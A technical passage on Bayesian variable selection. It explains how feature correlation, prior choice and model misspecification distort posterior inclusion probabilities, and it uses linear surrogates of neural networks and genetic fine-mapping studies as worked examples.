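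Lowering the error variance to 0.01 separates networks A and B even on realistic inputs. The second thermometer leaves only 0.2% of the variance in network A's output unexplained, which is easy to miss when the error variance is 0.25 but not when it is 0.01. Unlike real outcomes, a network's outputs contain no irreducible noise, so a surrogate that fits them very closely can distinguish between features that the outcome data could not. For a network with a more complicated shape, the surrogate may fit too poorly for this to work.

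The right distribution depends on what the analyst wants to know. Independent queries are appropriate for studying the effect of a stuck thermometer. Rows from the data are more relevant for describing the network's behaviour on ordinary days, even if the two thermometers then have similar PIPs.

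## What happens to inclusion probabilities when features are correlated?

When two features carry nearly the same information, the data can show that a model needs at least one of them without showing which. The posterior probability then spreads over the interchangeable features and can leave each with a low PIP, which statisticians call dilution. But the group inclusion probability (the posterior probability that at least one feature of a stated group is in the model) can stay close to 1. In the greenhouse, the outcome data gave each thermometer a PIP of 0.52, but the probability that the model contained at least one of them was almost 1. Correlation can also cause the opposite error, where a group of useless features gets a high group inclusion probability just because it has many members.

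### Exact copies of one feature

Suppose that k of the candidate features are exact copies of one another and are uncorrelated with the rest. Barbieri and colleagues analysed this case under the g-prior, using a generalised inverse of X_γᵀX_γ because the ordinary inverse doesn't exist when two columns are identical. For standardised features, this gives the sum of the copies' coefficients a prior variance of gσ²/n, however many copies are in the model. The copies affect the predictions only through that sum, so including one copy gives the same marginal likelihood as including ten.

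The rest is counting. If each feature has a fixed prior inclusion probability θ, the prior probability that no copy is in the model is (1 − θ)ᵏ. Let BF be the Bayes factor in favour of including the feature, and assume that the noise variance is known. Then

posterior odds that at least one copy is in = [1/(1 − θ)ᵏ − 1] × BF.

The data can't distinguish between models that differ only in which copies they contain, or how many. Once at least one copy is in, the posterior therefore divides among these models in the same proportions as the prior, which gives

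PIP of each copy = (group inclusion probability) × θ / (1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ).

The table shows each copy's PIP when the evidence for the feature is overwhelming, so that the group inclusion probability is essentially 1.

| Number of copies | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| θ = 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| θ = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

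With θ = 0.05 and ten copies, each copy has a PIP of 0.12. An analyst who looked only at the PIPs might discard all ten, although the model certainly needs one. As the number of copies grows, each PIP falls towards θ, because once another copy is almost certain to be in the model, the data provide no evidence about whether a given copy belongs there too.

Two copies of an essential feature always have PIPs slightly above one half, so both enter the median probability model. With three copies, the median probability model excludes all of them if θ is below about 0.38.

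### How copies can make a useless feature look necessary

With θ = 0.5, dilution is mild, but the prior odds of inclusion for a group of k copies are 2ᵏ − 1. For ten copies that is 1,023 to 1, so the analyst has assumed, probably without meaning to, that the feature is almost certain to matter. If the data then give a Bayes factor of 0.1, which is evidence against the feature, the posterior odds are still about 102 to 1 and the group inclusion probability is 0.99. With a single copy, the same evidence would give a PIP of 0.09.

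The individual PIPs are less misleading in this example. Each of the ten copies has a PIP of 0.496. When θ = 0.5, a copy's PIP exceeds one half only if the Bayes factor exceeds 1, however many copies there are, so the median probability model includes the copies exactly when it would include a single copy. But the PIP rises from 0.09 with one copy to almost 0.5 with ten, so it no longer shows that the evidence is against the feature.

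Barbieri and colleagues calculate how strong the evidence must be for the group inclusion probability to pass one half. With g = n and θ = 0.5, the condition is

z² > 2(1 + 1/n) × log(√(1 + n) / (2ᵏ − 1)),

where z is the number of standard errors between the feature's estimated coefficient and zero. The table applies this to 100 observations. Its last column gives the chance that a feature unrelated to the outcome would meet the condition.

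| Copies | Prior odds for the group | Required distance from zero, in standard errors | Chance for an unrelated feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.16 | 3% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.56 | 12% |
| 3 | 7 | 0.85 | 39% |
| 4 | 15 | none | 100% |

With four copies, the logarithm is negative, so even an estimated coefficient of exactly zero meets the condition. The evidence against such a feature is a factor of √101, or about 10, but the prior odds favor it by a factor of 15. Larger samples can produce stronger evidence against a feature, so a coefficient of zero needs more copies to meet the condition, such as seven at 10,000 observations.

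The copies may do little harm to prediction, because they add only one unnecessary feature. Barbieri and colleagues expect this harm to matter mainly when very small models would otherwise have most of the posterior probability. But a group inclusion probability of 0.99 for a useless feature is a serious error for someone who wants to know which features the data support.

### Why a prior on θ helps

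A beta prior on θ weakens this effect. If most of the other features are out of the model, θ is probably small, so each of the ten copies has a prior chance of inclusion below one half.

If θ has a uniform prior and two of 20 other candidate features are in the model, a formula that Barbieri and colleagues derive gives prior odds of 2.4 for a group of ten copies, compared with 1,023 when θ is fixed at 0.5. With a Bayes factor of 0.1, the group inclusion probability is 0.19 under the uniform prior and 0.99 under the fixed θ. This protection weakens as more of the other features enter the model. If ten of the 20 are in, the uniform prior gives prior odds of 239 and a group inclusion probability of 0.96.

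A prior on θ doesn't prevent dilution. In the example with two of the 20 other features in the model, each of the ten copies would have a PIP of only 0.19 even if the data made it certain that at least one copy belonged in the model. Avoiding both errors requires a prior that accounts for which features are interchangeable.

### Near copies and the choice of slab

Real features are rarely exact copies, and the g-prior treats near copies quite differently from exact ones. Barbieri and colleagues extend their result to near copies by letting the differences between the features shrink to zero, but this step fails. Two features that differ even slightly can produce a wider range of predictions than one, so the g-prior applies the full penalty of √(1 + g) for the extra coefficient. The penalty disappears only when the features are identical.

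This explains why each thermometer's PIP is 0.52 rather than 0.67, the value for two exact copies with θ = 0.5. The gap widens with more copies. The table compares ten exact copies with ten near copies for g = 100 and θ = 0.5, assuming the small differences between the near copies don't help predict the outcome.

| | Exact copies | Near copies |
|---|---|---|
| PIP of each when the group is certain | 0.50 | 0.15 |
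| Group inclusion probability when the Bayes factor is 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| PIP of each when the Bayes factor is 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

Dilution therefore affects near copies more than exact copies, but near copies inflate the group inclusion probability less. The value of 0.61 is still high for a useless feature, about what ten unrelated noise features would have as a group if each had a PIP of 0.09.

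Independent slabs have no such jump, but they make the model's marginal likelihood depend on how many copies of a feature it contains, even though the copies are identical. If each of j copies has its own slab with variance τ², the sum of their coefficients has prior variance jτ². For example, if the estimate lies three standard errors from zero and each slab has a standard deviation of ten standard errors, the Bayes factor in favour of the feature is 8.6 for a model with one copy and 2.8 for a model with ten. This is Lindley's paradox again, since adding copies widens the slab on their sum.

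With two features and independent slabs, the penalty for adding the second feature falls smoothly as their correlation rises. For 40 observations, Malsiner-Walli and Wagner's formula gives a penalty factor of 1.7 at a correlation of 0.99 and about 1.4 as the features become identical, while the g-prior's penalty stays at 6.4.

Under either slab, correlation also weakens the evidence for including a second feature. For a given estimated coefficient, the improvement in fit from adding the feature is proportional to 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two features. Suppose the second feature's estimated coefficient is 0.7, the noise variance is 1, and there are 40 observations. If the first feature is already in the model and θ = 0.5, the second feature's inclusion probability under the g-prior is above 0.999 when r = 0 and 0.49 when r = 0.9.

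Malsiner-Walli and Wagner also ran their nine-feature simulation with uncorrelated features. Three features had a strong effect (a coefficient of 2), three had a weak effect (0.2) and three had none. Nearly all the strong features had PIPs above one half in every data set. For the other six features, the table shows the number of data sets, out of 100, in which each had a PIP above one half under a point-mass spike.

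| | Uncorrelated features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Independent slabs, no effect | 11 to 13 | 44 to 58 |
| Independent slabs, weak effect | 25 to 26 | 50 to 60 |
| g-prior, no effect | 8 to 11 | 2 to 6 |
| g-prior, weak effect | 23 to 25 | 6 to 10 |

Correlation raised the PIPs under independent slabs and lowered them under the g-prior. Switching priors changed which mistakes occurred, but it didn't help to distinguish weak effects from none. Of the 600 decisions about features with weak or no effects, 258 were wrong under independent slabs and 257 under the g-prior when the features were uncorrelated. With correlated features, the totals rose to 288 and 287.

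### How much data it takes to separate correlated features

Unlike exact copies, imperfectly correlated features can be told apart with enough data. *Variations of Power-Expected-Posterior Priors in Normal Regression Models* (Fouskakis, Ntzoufras and Perrakis, 2016) reports simulations with ten features and a noise variance of 1. Three of the features had real effects, with coefficients of 0.3, 0.5 and 1. The simulations compared independent features with features whose pairwise correlations were all 0.9, using 100 data sets at each of several sample sizes. The five slab priors tested, including the g-prior, gave similar results.

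With independent features, the feature with a coefficient of 0.5 had consistently high PIPs from 100 observations, and the one with a coefficient of 0.3 did by 500. With correlated features, the 0.5 feature needed at least 500 observations to have consistently high PIPs. The 0.3 feature needed about 1,000 for its median PIP to exceed one half, and even then its PIP varied widely between data sets. The strongest feature could be clearly identified by 100 observations even with correlations.

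The delay is about as large as expected. When all ten features are in the model, the other nine predict 89% of each feature's variance. Only the remaining 11% helps estimate that feature's separate coefficient, so the same precision takes about nine times as many observations as with uncorrelated features.

The features with no effect had low PIPs even in small correlated samples. So the main problem with correlation in these data was that it made real but modest effects look doubtful. An analyst with 500 observations could easily have concluded that the feature with a coefficient of 0.3 didn't matter.

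A more direct experiment varies the correlation between just two features. Filippozzi, Urteaga and Agostinelli (2026), in *Conjugate priors for Bayesian Variable Selection in exponential family Generalized Linear Models*, generated an outcome from x_1 alone and built the second feature as

x_2 = w x_1 + (1 − w) × noise,

with w between 0 and 1. They fitted their own variable selection method to 100 observations, repeated this with 20 random seeds for each w, and recorded the share of the two inclusion indicators that the method got right.

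For a linear model, average accuracy was stable up to w = 0.97, although it varied more between runs from w = 0.9, and several runs fell below 0.5. For a Poisson model, which predicts counts, average accuracy was stable up to w = 0.85, but the variation between runs grew quickly from w = 0.8. Beyond w = 0.85, accuracy ranged from 0 to 1. An accuracy of 0 means that the method kept the redundant feature and dropped the one that generated the outcome.

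If x_1 and the noise both have variance 1, a weight of w gives a correlation of w/√(w² + (1 − w)²), so a weight of 0.8 gives a correlation of 0.97. The stable ranges therefore extend to correlations of about 0.9995 for the linear model and 0.985 for the Poisson model, so the method looks robust even to very strong correlation.

But there is no general correlation at which selection breaks down. In a linear model where only x_1 matters, with coefficient β and noise variance σ², the expected logarithm of the Bayes factor for x_1 alone against x_2 alone is about

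nβ²(1 − r²) / (2σ²).

With 100 observations and β = σ, this corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 13,000 at a correlation of 0.9, but only 2.7 at 0.99 and 1.1 at 0.999. With a larger effect, less noise or more data, the analyst could separate more highly correlated features. If the plants' need for water depended only on the first thermometer, with β = 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, about 750 observations would be enough to favour it over the second by 20 to 1, on average, despite their correlation of 0.999.

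### Looking at correlated features together

Researchers can miss these patterns if they look at each PIP separately. In *Bayesian Variable Selection Under Collinearity*, Ghosh and Ghattas (2015) used real and simulated data to show that individual and joint summaries can conflict on how important strongly correlated features are. In their simulations, the joint summaries were more appropriate. They recommend routinely checking the correlations among the features and calculating joint inclusion probabilities alongside the PIPs.

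They trace the conflict to a multimodal posterior, one with several separate peaks. In the greenhouse data, the model with only the first thermometer has a posterior probability of 0.48, as does the model with only the second. The model with both has 0.04, and the model with neither has almost none. Each thermometer therefore has a PIP of 0.52, which describes neither of the two good models. Two unrelated features with PIPs of 0.52 would look the same in a list of PIPs, but the probability that the model contains neither would be 0.23.

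The term "joint inclusion probability" can be confusing because different works use it for different quantities. In *BayesVarSel*, a software package for the programming language R, it means the probability that both features are in the model. Barbieri and colleagues call the probability that at least one is in a "joint" probability. For the thermometers, these two quantities are 0.04 and almost 1. They are related by

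P(at least one in) = PIP_1 + PIP_2 − P(both in).

The probability that a model contains both of two features is hard to interpret without each feature's own posterior inclusion probability (PIP). In an example on crime rates, *BayesVarSel* (2016) reports a probability of 0.22 that the model contains both of two measures of police spending. The group inclusion probability, which is the probability that the model contains at least one of them, would be 0.98 if each had a PIP of 0.6, but only 0.38 if each had a PIP of 0.3.

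Economists have developed measures of "jointness" to describe whether features tend to enter a model together. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) discusses one that divides the probability that both features are in the model by the probability that exactly one is. For the thermometers, the ratio is 0.04/0.96, or about 0.04, so they are close substitutes. For two unrelated features with PIPs of 0.52, it would be 0.54.

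Correlated features can also explain much more together than separately. Ghosh and Li (2025), in *Bayesian Variable Selection in Multivariate Regression Under Collinearity in the Design Matrix*, simulated ten features and four outcomes. Only the first two features affected the outcomes. Their coefficients were 1.25 and −1 for every outcome, and their correlation was 0.7. Because the two features tend to rise together but have opposite effects, they partly cancel each other out. A model with both accounts for 0.81 units of variance in each outcome, but a model with only the first accounts for 0.30 and one with only the second for 0.02.

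With 40 observations, the spike-and-slab model estimated all eight real coefficients as almost exactly zero. With 200 observations, its estimates were between 1.19 and 1.25 for the first feature and between −1.07 and −1.00 for the second. Ghosh and Li report average coefficients, not PIPs, but the near-zero averages with 40 observations suggest that the fitted models mostly left both features out.

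Besides the correlation among the features, the random errors in the four outcomes contributed, because they had correlations of 0.9 that the model had to estimate at the same time. When Ghosh and Li fitted a separate regression to each outcome, they got coefficients of 0.85 to 1.03 and −1.02 to −0.92 from the same 40 observations, so the data had enough information to estimate the coefficients even though the more complicated model estimated them poorly.

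### When the median probability model predicts well

The median probability model keeps or drops each feature according to its individual PIP, so dilution can affect the model's predictions. A single model is optimal if its predictions come closest, in squared error, to the average prediction over all models, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The error is measured on new cases whose features resemble those in the data.

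Barbieri and Berger proved this optimality for uncorrelated features and for a nested sequence of models, each adding one feature to the previous one. These results originally covered the g-prior and similar priors. Barbieri and colleagues extended the result for uncorrelated features to any prior that treats the coefficients independently, including George and McCulloch's two-normal prior. If a feature is uncorrelated with all the others, its own PIP is enough to decide whether it belongs in the optimal model, however strongly the others are correlated with each other.

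When features are exact copies of each other under the g-prior, the optimal model contains at least one copy, no matter which or how many, if the group inclusion probability exceeds one half. The median probability model contains either all of the copies or none, and it is suboptimal only when the group inclusion probability is above one half but each copy's PIP is below one half.

Barbieri and colleagues tested 6,025 combinations of correlations and sample sizes for two features to see how often the median probability model fails in less extreme cases. They used the g-prior with θ = 0.5 and samples of 10, 50 or 100 observations. The correlation between the features ranged from −0.9 to 0.9, excluding zero. The features' correlations with the outcome covered values typical of three scenarios.

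| Scenario | Cases | Median probability model is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Both features matter | 1,602 | 92.1% |
| One feature matters | 2,100 | 85.2% |
| Neither feature matters | 2,323 | 84.5% |

Across all scenarios, the median probability model was optimal in 98.1% of cases when the correlation between the features was 0.1 in either direction, and in 75.0% when it was 0.9. The corresponding figures for the most probable model were 96.9% and 71.3%. The two models usually agreed. Where they differed in accuracy, the median probability model was better in 162 cases and worse in 44. These percentages come from a grid of possible cases rather than real data sets, so they show the effect of correlation better than they predict how often either model would fail in practice.

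With two features, when at least one of the two rules missed the optimal model, the median probability model's squared distance from the average prediction was typically only 2% to 3% larger than the optimal model's. With three features and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, failures were more common and the excess distance was larger. The median probability model was optimal in 71% of those cases, and its typical excess was 46%. The most probable model was optimal in 63%, and its typical excess was 41%.

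Almost all of the failures in the two-feature study came from choosing too few features. Dilution can cause this. For example, if two features are nearly identical, the posterior probabilities might be 0.3 for neither, 0.3 for each one alone, and 0.1 for both. Each PIP is then 0.4, so the median probability model is empty, even though the group inclusion probability is 0.7. The prediction averaged over models includes about 70% of the features' contribution. The empty model undershoots that average by about 70% of the contribution, while a model with either feature alone overshoots it by only about 30%.

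The median probability model fails worst when a crucial feature has many copies or near copies. In the earlier example with ten copies and θ = 0.05, it would leave out every copy and lose the feature's entire contribution. Leaving out every copy is an advantage if the feature is useless, because the average over all models may include the copies just because there are so many. Barbieri and colleagues judge that the loss from missing a crucial feature is typically larger than the gain from ignoring a useless one. If the feature is helpful but not crucial, they expect little harm either way.

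### When a divided probability is correct

If the data can't show which of two features affects the outcome, a posterior that divides its probability between them accurately represents that uncertainty, so a low PIP caused by dilution isn't necessarily a mistake. A method that confidently picked one feature would be worse, even if its predictions were just as good. In Filippozzi and colleagues' most correlated Poisson runs, for example, such a method could easily have picked the wrong one.

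Whether the group inclusion probability is also right depends on the analyst's prior beliefs. Barbieri and colleagues give the example of a set of highly correlated genes. If the analyst thought each gene had a separate one-half chance of belonging in the model, the high prior probability for the group would be justified, and so would the resulting posterior. If the analyst meant to give the whole set a one-half chance, the same calculation would use the wrong prior. The arithmetic is identical in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the output which prior the analyst intended.

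PIPs also depend on which features are candidates. Before analysing air pollution and death rates in American cities, Filippozzi and colleagues dropped hydrocarbon pollution from the candidate features because its correlation with nitric oxide pollution was 0.99. This prevents dilution between the two, but the PIP of nitric oxides then covers both pollutants. A reader who didn't know about the dropped feature could mistake evidence about either pollutant for evidence about nitric oxides in particular. Even with only the other 15 features, the sampler visited 3,025 different models, and it remained unclear whether many of the features should be included.

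A PIP can be a poor measure of reliance even when the posterior is correct. Suppose the greenhouse has ten thermometers with almost identical readings, and with θ = 0.05 each has a PIP of about 0.1. One network uses only the first thermometer, and another averages all ten. The first thermometer's PIP is the same in both cases, but if it gets stuck at its average reading, the first network's squared error rises by 1.00, as network A's did, while the averaging network's rises by only 0.01.

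## What happens when the statistical model is wrong?

A PIP adds up probabilities over a list of models, and the statistical model is misspecified if none of them can match the process that produced the data. A linear surrogate of a neural network is almost always misspecified. Its PIPs can still be very close to 0 or 1, but they describe the best approximation on the list, which may leave out a feature that the network uses and include one the network doesn't use.

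### The closest model on the list

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far a model is from the truth. It is the average of log(true probability / model probability) over data from the true process, and it is zero if the two probabilities always agree.

As the data accumulate, the posterior normally concentrates on the model with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution of the data. If several models tie, it concentrates on the smallest of them. In a linear regression with normal errors, that model uses the smallest set of features that achieves the lowest possible mean squared error for a linear prediction. This set need not contain the features that actually produce the outcome. *Concentration of posterior model probabilities and normalized L0 criteria* (Rossell, 2018) studies how quickly the posterior concentrates.

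Rossell also shows that ignoring a nonlinear effect, or omitting a relevant feature, makes the power to detect the features that belong in the model drop exponentially. The part of the outcome that the model misses acts as extra noise. For example, suppose a feature has unit variance and a coefficient of 0.3, the noise variance is 1, and there are 200 observations. With a g-prior, g = n and θ = 0.5, the feature's PIP is 0.998, ignoring sampling variation. If another feature has a curved effect that the linear model can't represent, and that effect adds 3 to the variance, the PIP falls to 0.40.

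### A network that multiplies and a network that squares

Suppose a network computes x_1x_2, and the analyst draws both inputs independently from a standard normal distribution. The network uses both inputs. Shuffling either one produces a mean squared change of 2 in the output, which is twice the output's variance.

A linear surrogate can't detect an interaction in which raising x_1 raises the output when x_2 is positive and lowers it by just as much when x_2 is negative. The two effects cancel, so the best linear coefficient of each input is zero and the closest linear model includes neither input.

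Suppose a second network computes x_1² and ignores x_2, but in the data x_2 equals x_1² plus independent noise with a variance of 0.5. The output has no linear relationship with x_1, because it rises equally on either side of x_1 = 0, but it has a strong linear relationship with x_2. The table gives the PIPs for 1,000 queries under a g-prior with g = 1,000 and θ = 0.5, again ignoring sampling variation.

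| Network computes | Queries | PIP of x_1 | PIP of x_2 | Inputs the network uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1x_2 | Independent inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | Both |
| x_1² | Rows from the data | 0.03 | 1.00 | x_1 only |
| x_1² | Independent inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | x_1 only |

Independent queries remove the false positive for x_2 but don't reveal that the second network uses x_1. More queries make the errors worse, since the low PIPs keep falling.

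Measuring the share of the output's variation that the surrogate reproduces would reveal the first failure, where that share is close to 0%, but not the second. When the rows come from the data, the surrogate reproduces 80% of the variation in the squaring network's output using only an input that the network ignores.

The results also depend on where the queries are centred. If x_1 has a mean of 1 instead of 0, the product has a linear coefficient of 1 on x_2 and still 0 on x_1. The PIP of x_2 then goes to 1, although the network hasn't changed.

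Sampling variation adds another problem. The surrogate assumes that its errors have the same variance everywhere, but the multiplying network's outputs vary more when the inputs are far from zero, so the estimated coefficients vary about √3 times as much as the surrogate assumes. With 1,000 queries, each input has about a 13% chance of a PIP above one half, compared with 0.9% if the error variance were constant. Rossell likewise finds that unequal error variances may inflate false positives. Here the false positives are inputs that the network uses, but they would usually disappear if an analyst repeated the queries.

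Adding squares and pairwise products to the surrogate's candidate features fixes the problem in both examples. The relevant probability for an input is then its group inclusion probability, which is the probability that the model includes at least one term containing that input. With 20 inputs, this raises the number of candidate terms from 20 to 230. The surrogate will still be wrong if the network computes something more complicated.

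Huggins and Miller (2020) give a less artificial example in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*. They simulated ten strongly correlated features and an outcome equal to the cube of feature 5, plus noise. The odd-numbered features had more extreme values than the even-numbered ones. When they limited the linear models to one feature, the posterior correctly concentrated on feature 5. When they allowed two, the best models contained either features 2 and 3 or features 7 and 8.

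By their formulas, each of these pairs explains 47.8% of the outcome's variance, while feature 5 explains 39.0% alone and 47.1% with feature 4. A linear combination of two neighbours with different extremes approximates the cube better than feature 5 alone, and the pairs further away happen to do this slightly better. Feature 5, the only feature that affects the outcome, therefore gets a PIP near zero with enough data.

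### Why two wrong models rarely share the probability

Huggins and Miller's two best pairs are equally good. With 50,000 observations, the posterior concentrated on one pair in about half of the simulated data sets and on the other pair in the rest, instead of giving each pair a probability of one half.

Suppose the plants' need for water depends only on sunlight, which nobody measures. Air temperature and soil dryness each have a correlation of 0.6 with sunlight, and their errors as proxies for it are unrelated. The analyst allows only one of them in the model. The log Bayes factor comparing the temperature model with the dryness model is a sum with one term per observation, positive if temperature predicted that observation better and negative if dryness did. The terms average zero, but their sum is a random walk whose typical size grows with the square root of the number of observations.

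| Observations | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the log Bayes factor | 7.7 | 24 | 77 |
| Samples in which both PIPs are between 0.01 and 0.99 | 45% | 15% | 5% |

A log Bayes factor of 24 means odds of more than 20 billion to one. A fresh sample could easily give similar odds in favour of the other feature. But if the features are exact copies, every term in the sum is zero, so their PIPs stay split no matter how much data there is.

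This particular problem goes away if the analyst allows both features in the model. Together, the two poor proxies explain 53% of the variance, compared with 36% for one alone, so both would normally have PIPs near 1 with even 100 observations. Overconfidence is a danger when no candidate model includes both features, or when the second feature adds too little to overcome the penalty for including it.

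The greenhouse thermometers are an example of the latter. Their PIPs would both be 0.52 if the data showed exactly the expected relationship. In actual samples of 1,000 days, the log Bayes factor between the thermometers has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so one thermometer would have a PIP above 0.9 in more than 40% of samples, even though the outcome depends equally on both.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, work out the general pattern. They distinguish three cases for two models that are equally far from the truth:

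- If the models are essentially identical, the posterior probability settles at a fixed value, such as one half.
- If the models differ but make the same predictions at their best-fitting values, the probability varies from one data set to another, however large the data sets are.
- If the models make different predictions even at their best-fitting values, the probability goes to 0 in half of the data sets and to 1 in the other half.

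They illustrate the last case with a fair coin and two wrong models, one with a 40% chance of heads and the other with 60%. The posterior probability of each model is between 0.01 and 0.99 only if the number of heads is within about five of half the tosses. This happens in 27% of experiments with 1,000 tosses, but in only 0.9% of experiments with a million.

Even when one model is slightly closer to the truth, the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable", as Yang and Zhu put it. They changed the first model's chance of heads from 40% to 42%. This made it the better model, which the method would favor given enough tosses. With 1,000 tosses, however, the worse model still got a probability above 0.99 in 14.8% of experiments.

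Assuming too small an error variance can also make the probabilities overconfident. Yang and Zhu compare two wrong models of a fair balance, one in which it reads too low and one in which it reads too high. With the correct error variance, one of the models gets a probability above 0.99 in about 2% of data sets. If the analyst assumes one-ninth of the true variance, this rises to about 44%. An analyst who sets a surrogate's error variance far below its actual misfit would risk the same overconfidence.

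Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why studies of evolution so often report near-certain family trees that contradict one another. In one of their simulations, the model of how DNA changes was wrong, but the true tree was still the closest candidate. With 10,000 DNA sites, the true tree got a probability below 1% in a quarter of the data sets. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich and colleagues, 2020) also documents overconfidence in prominent applications from economics and neuroscience.

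### When the posterior prefers ever larger models

The posterior can also take a very long time to reach the closest model. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal*, simulated an outcome that depended on four features, each with a coefficient of 0.1. The candidate models used the first p features, with p from 0 to 50. The linear relationship and the average noise variance were correct, but the noise was uneven. In about half the observations, the outcome and all the features were zero, and the rest had twice the average noise variance.

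Although the zero observations lie exactly on the correct line, the posterior moved to models with more and more irrelevant features as the sample grew, and its predictions were poor. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, and it needed more data with 100 candidate features than with 50. When the noise variance was the same for every observation, the same method worked very well with either number of features.

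This happens because an average over many wrong models can predict better than the best single one. A large model can fit the zero observations with a small noise variance and account for the noisy observations with uncertainty about many coefficients, which has no effect when every feature is zero. Its marginal likelihood is high because the average prediction is good, even though most of the individual models behind it are bad. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. By about 90 observations in one run, the averaged prediction had a lead that would have had probability below e⁻³⁰ if the model and prior had been right.

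Their remedy is to give the data less weight:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η,

where the learning rate η is between 0 and 1. If the noise variance is known, setting η to 0.4 has the same effect as multiplying that variance by 2.5. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η by predicting each observation from the earlier ones. It scores the individual parameter values in the posterior, not their averaged prediction, so hypercompression can't improve the score. SafeBayes quickly found the right number of features in the uneven data and was only slightly worse than the ordinary posterior when the model was correct.

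Surrogates of networks seem likely to have uneven errors. A network with ReLU units can be exactly linear in one region and strongly curved elsewhere, so a linear surrogate may fit some queries almost perfectly and others badly. However, Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments didn't involve networks, and they chose their data to make the problem severe.

### Bagged posteriors

Huggins and Miller's remedy is to average the posterior over many resampled data sets, a procedure known as bagging:

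1. Draw M observations at random from the N in the data, with replacement.
2. Compute the PIPs from this new data set as usual.
3. Repeat this about 100 times and average each feature's PIPs.

If the PIPs vary greatly between resampled data sets, their average will be far from 0 and 1. For example, suppose that in a sample of 1,000 days, the log Bayes factor for air temperature over soil dryness is 24. The ordinary posterior gives temperature a probability of essentially 1. Huggins and Miller's theory gives a bagged probability of about 0.84 if M = N and about 0.66 if M = N^0.75 (178 observations).

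Bagging also makes serious mistakes rarer when one model is better. Suppose the expected log Bayes factor in favour of the better model is twice its standard deviation. In large samples, the ordinary posterior will overwhelmingly favour the worse model in about 1 of every 50 experiments. With M = N, the bagged posterior gives the worse model a probability above 0.9 in about 7 of every 100,000 experiments.

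Smaller resampled data sets give more stable but less decisive results. Huggins and Miller recommend a resampled size of M = N^0.95 by default, or M = N^0.75 if the model is badly wrong and there are plenty of data. For N = 10,000 observations, these sizes are about 6,300 and 1,000. In their simulation with the cubed feature, the bagged posterior with M = N or N^0.95 spread its probability over features 2, 3, 7 and 8. With smaller M, it was more stable and gave more probability to features 4, 5 and 6, so it partly recovered the feature that mattered but didn't single it out.

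The same resampling provides a test for misspecification. The analyst fits the model with all the features and compares the ordinary posterior variance v of a coefficient with its bagged variance v*. With M = N, the mismatch index is

1 − 2v/v*.

If the model is right and the sample is large, v* is about twice v and the index is near zero. An index of 0.5 means v* is four times v, so the ordinary posterior is too confident. Huggins and Miller treat an index above 0.3 as a warning. The index is undefined if v* is no larger than v, which can result from severe misspecification, a small sample or strong collinearity.

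On real data, the largest index over all the parameters was 0.03 for diabetes, 0.62 for house prices in Boston and 1.00 for house prices in California. Each data set was then divided into three or five parts, and the PIPs were computed separately in each. The bagged PIPs generally differed less between parts than the ordinary PIPs and were closer to those from the full data.

Bagging can't add a term the model lacks. In the squaring example, x_2 would have a PIP near 1 in every resampled set of queries, so its bagged PIP would also be near 1. Stable PIPs can therefore be wrong.

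### How often are high PIPs right in genetics?

PIPs are well calibrated if, for example, about nine in ten features with a PIP of 0.9 affect the outcome. The largest tests of calibration come from genetic fine-mapping, in which researchers try to find which variants in a stretch of DNA cause its association with a trait. Neighbouring variants are often highly correlated, and studies can include hundreds of thousands of people.

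Nobody knows the true causal variants in real data, so Cui, Elzur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving fine-mapping by modeling infinitesimal effects*, tested whether PIPs stayed consistent when the sample was larger. For ten traits, such as height and cholesterol, they ran two popular programs, SuSiE and FINEMAP, on a random subsample of 100,000 people and on the full group of about 366,000. The replication failure rate is the share of variants with a PIP above 0.9 in the subsample whose PIP was below 0.1 in the full group.

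The failure rate was 15% for SuSiE and 12% for FINEMAP. If the PIPs had been well calibrated, only about 2% of the high-PIP variants would have been false. In simulations where the model was correct, the failure rate matched the expected figure.

When a variant fails to replicate, either of its two PIPs could be wrong. The variants that failed were less likely than those that replicated to be in parts of the genome with a known function, which suggests that many were false positives. But they were more likely to be there than variants in general, so some of the low PIPs in the full group may have been wrong instead.

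Cui, Elzur and colleagues then simulated several possible causes. Missing causal variants, measurement noise in the genetic data and an unrealistic prior on effect sizes did not make the PIPs too high. Differences in ancestry did, but only with a simpler method of analysis than the one they had used on the real data. The main cause in their simulations was many small effects that the programs assumed to be exactly zero. When these effects accounted for 75% of the genetic contribution to the trait, only about 80% of the variants with PIPs of at least 0.9 were causal, compared with an expected 97%. Variants with small effects were counted as causal, so the remaining 20% or so had no effect at all.

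Their remedy gives every variant a small random effect in addition to any large one. For FINEMAP, this means replacing the point-mass spike with a narrow normal one, as in George and McCulloch's two-normal prior, and estimating the spike's width from the data. The new versions of both programs failed less often on the real data, but still more often than in the simulations with a correct model. They also found 16% fewer variants with high PIPs.

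Other modelling errors can be worse. *FINEMAP-miss* reports that FINEMAP was severely miscalibrated in simulations that combined several studies, some of which lacked data on certain variants. In most ranges of PIPs, far fewer variants were causal than the PIPs implied. Wu, Zheng and colleagues report better error control and replication from analysing the whole genome together instead of one region at a time (*Genome-wide fine-mapping improves identification of causal variants*).

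The finding about small effects is probably relevant to networks, because ordinary training leaves most inputs with some influence. A surrogate with a point-mass spike makes the same assumption as the original SuSiE and FINEMAP. But the failure rates of 12% and 15% depend on the correlations and effect sizes in human DNA, so they don't predict how often a surrogate's high PIPs would be wrong.

### When the more realistic model does worse

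A more realistic model can do worse than a simpler one. In Ghosh and Li's simulation with four outcomes and 40 observations, the model that allowed for correlated errors shrank both real effects almost to zero, while separate regressions recovered them.

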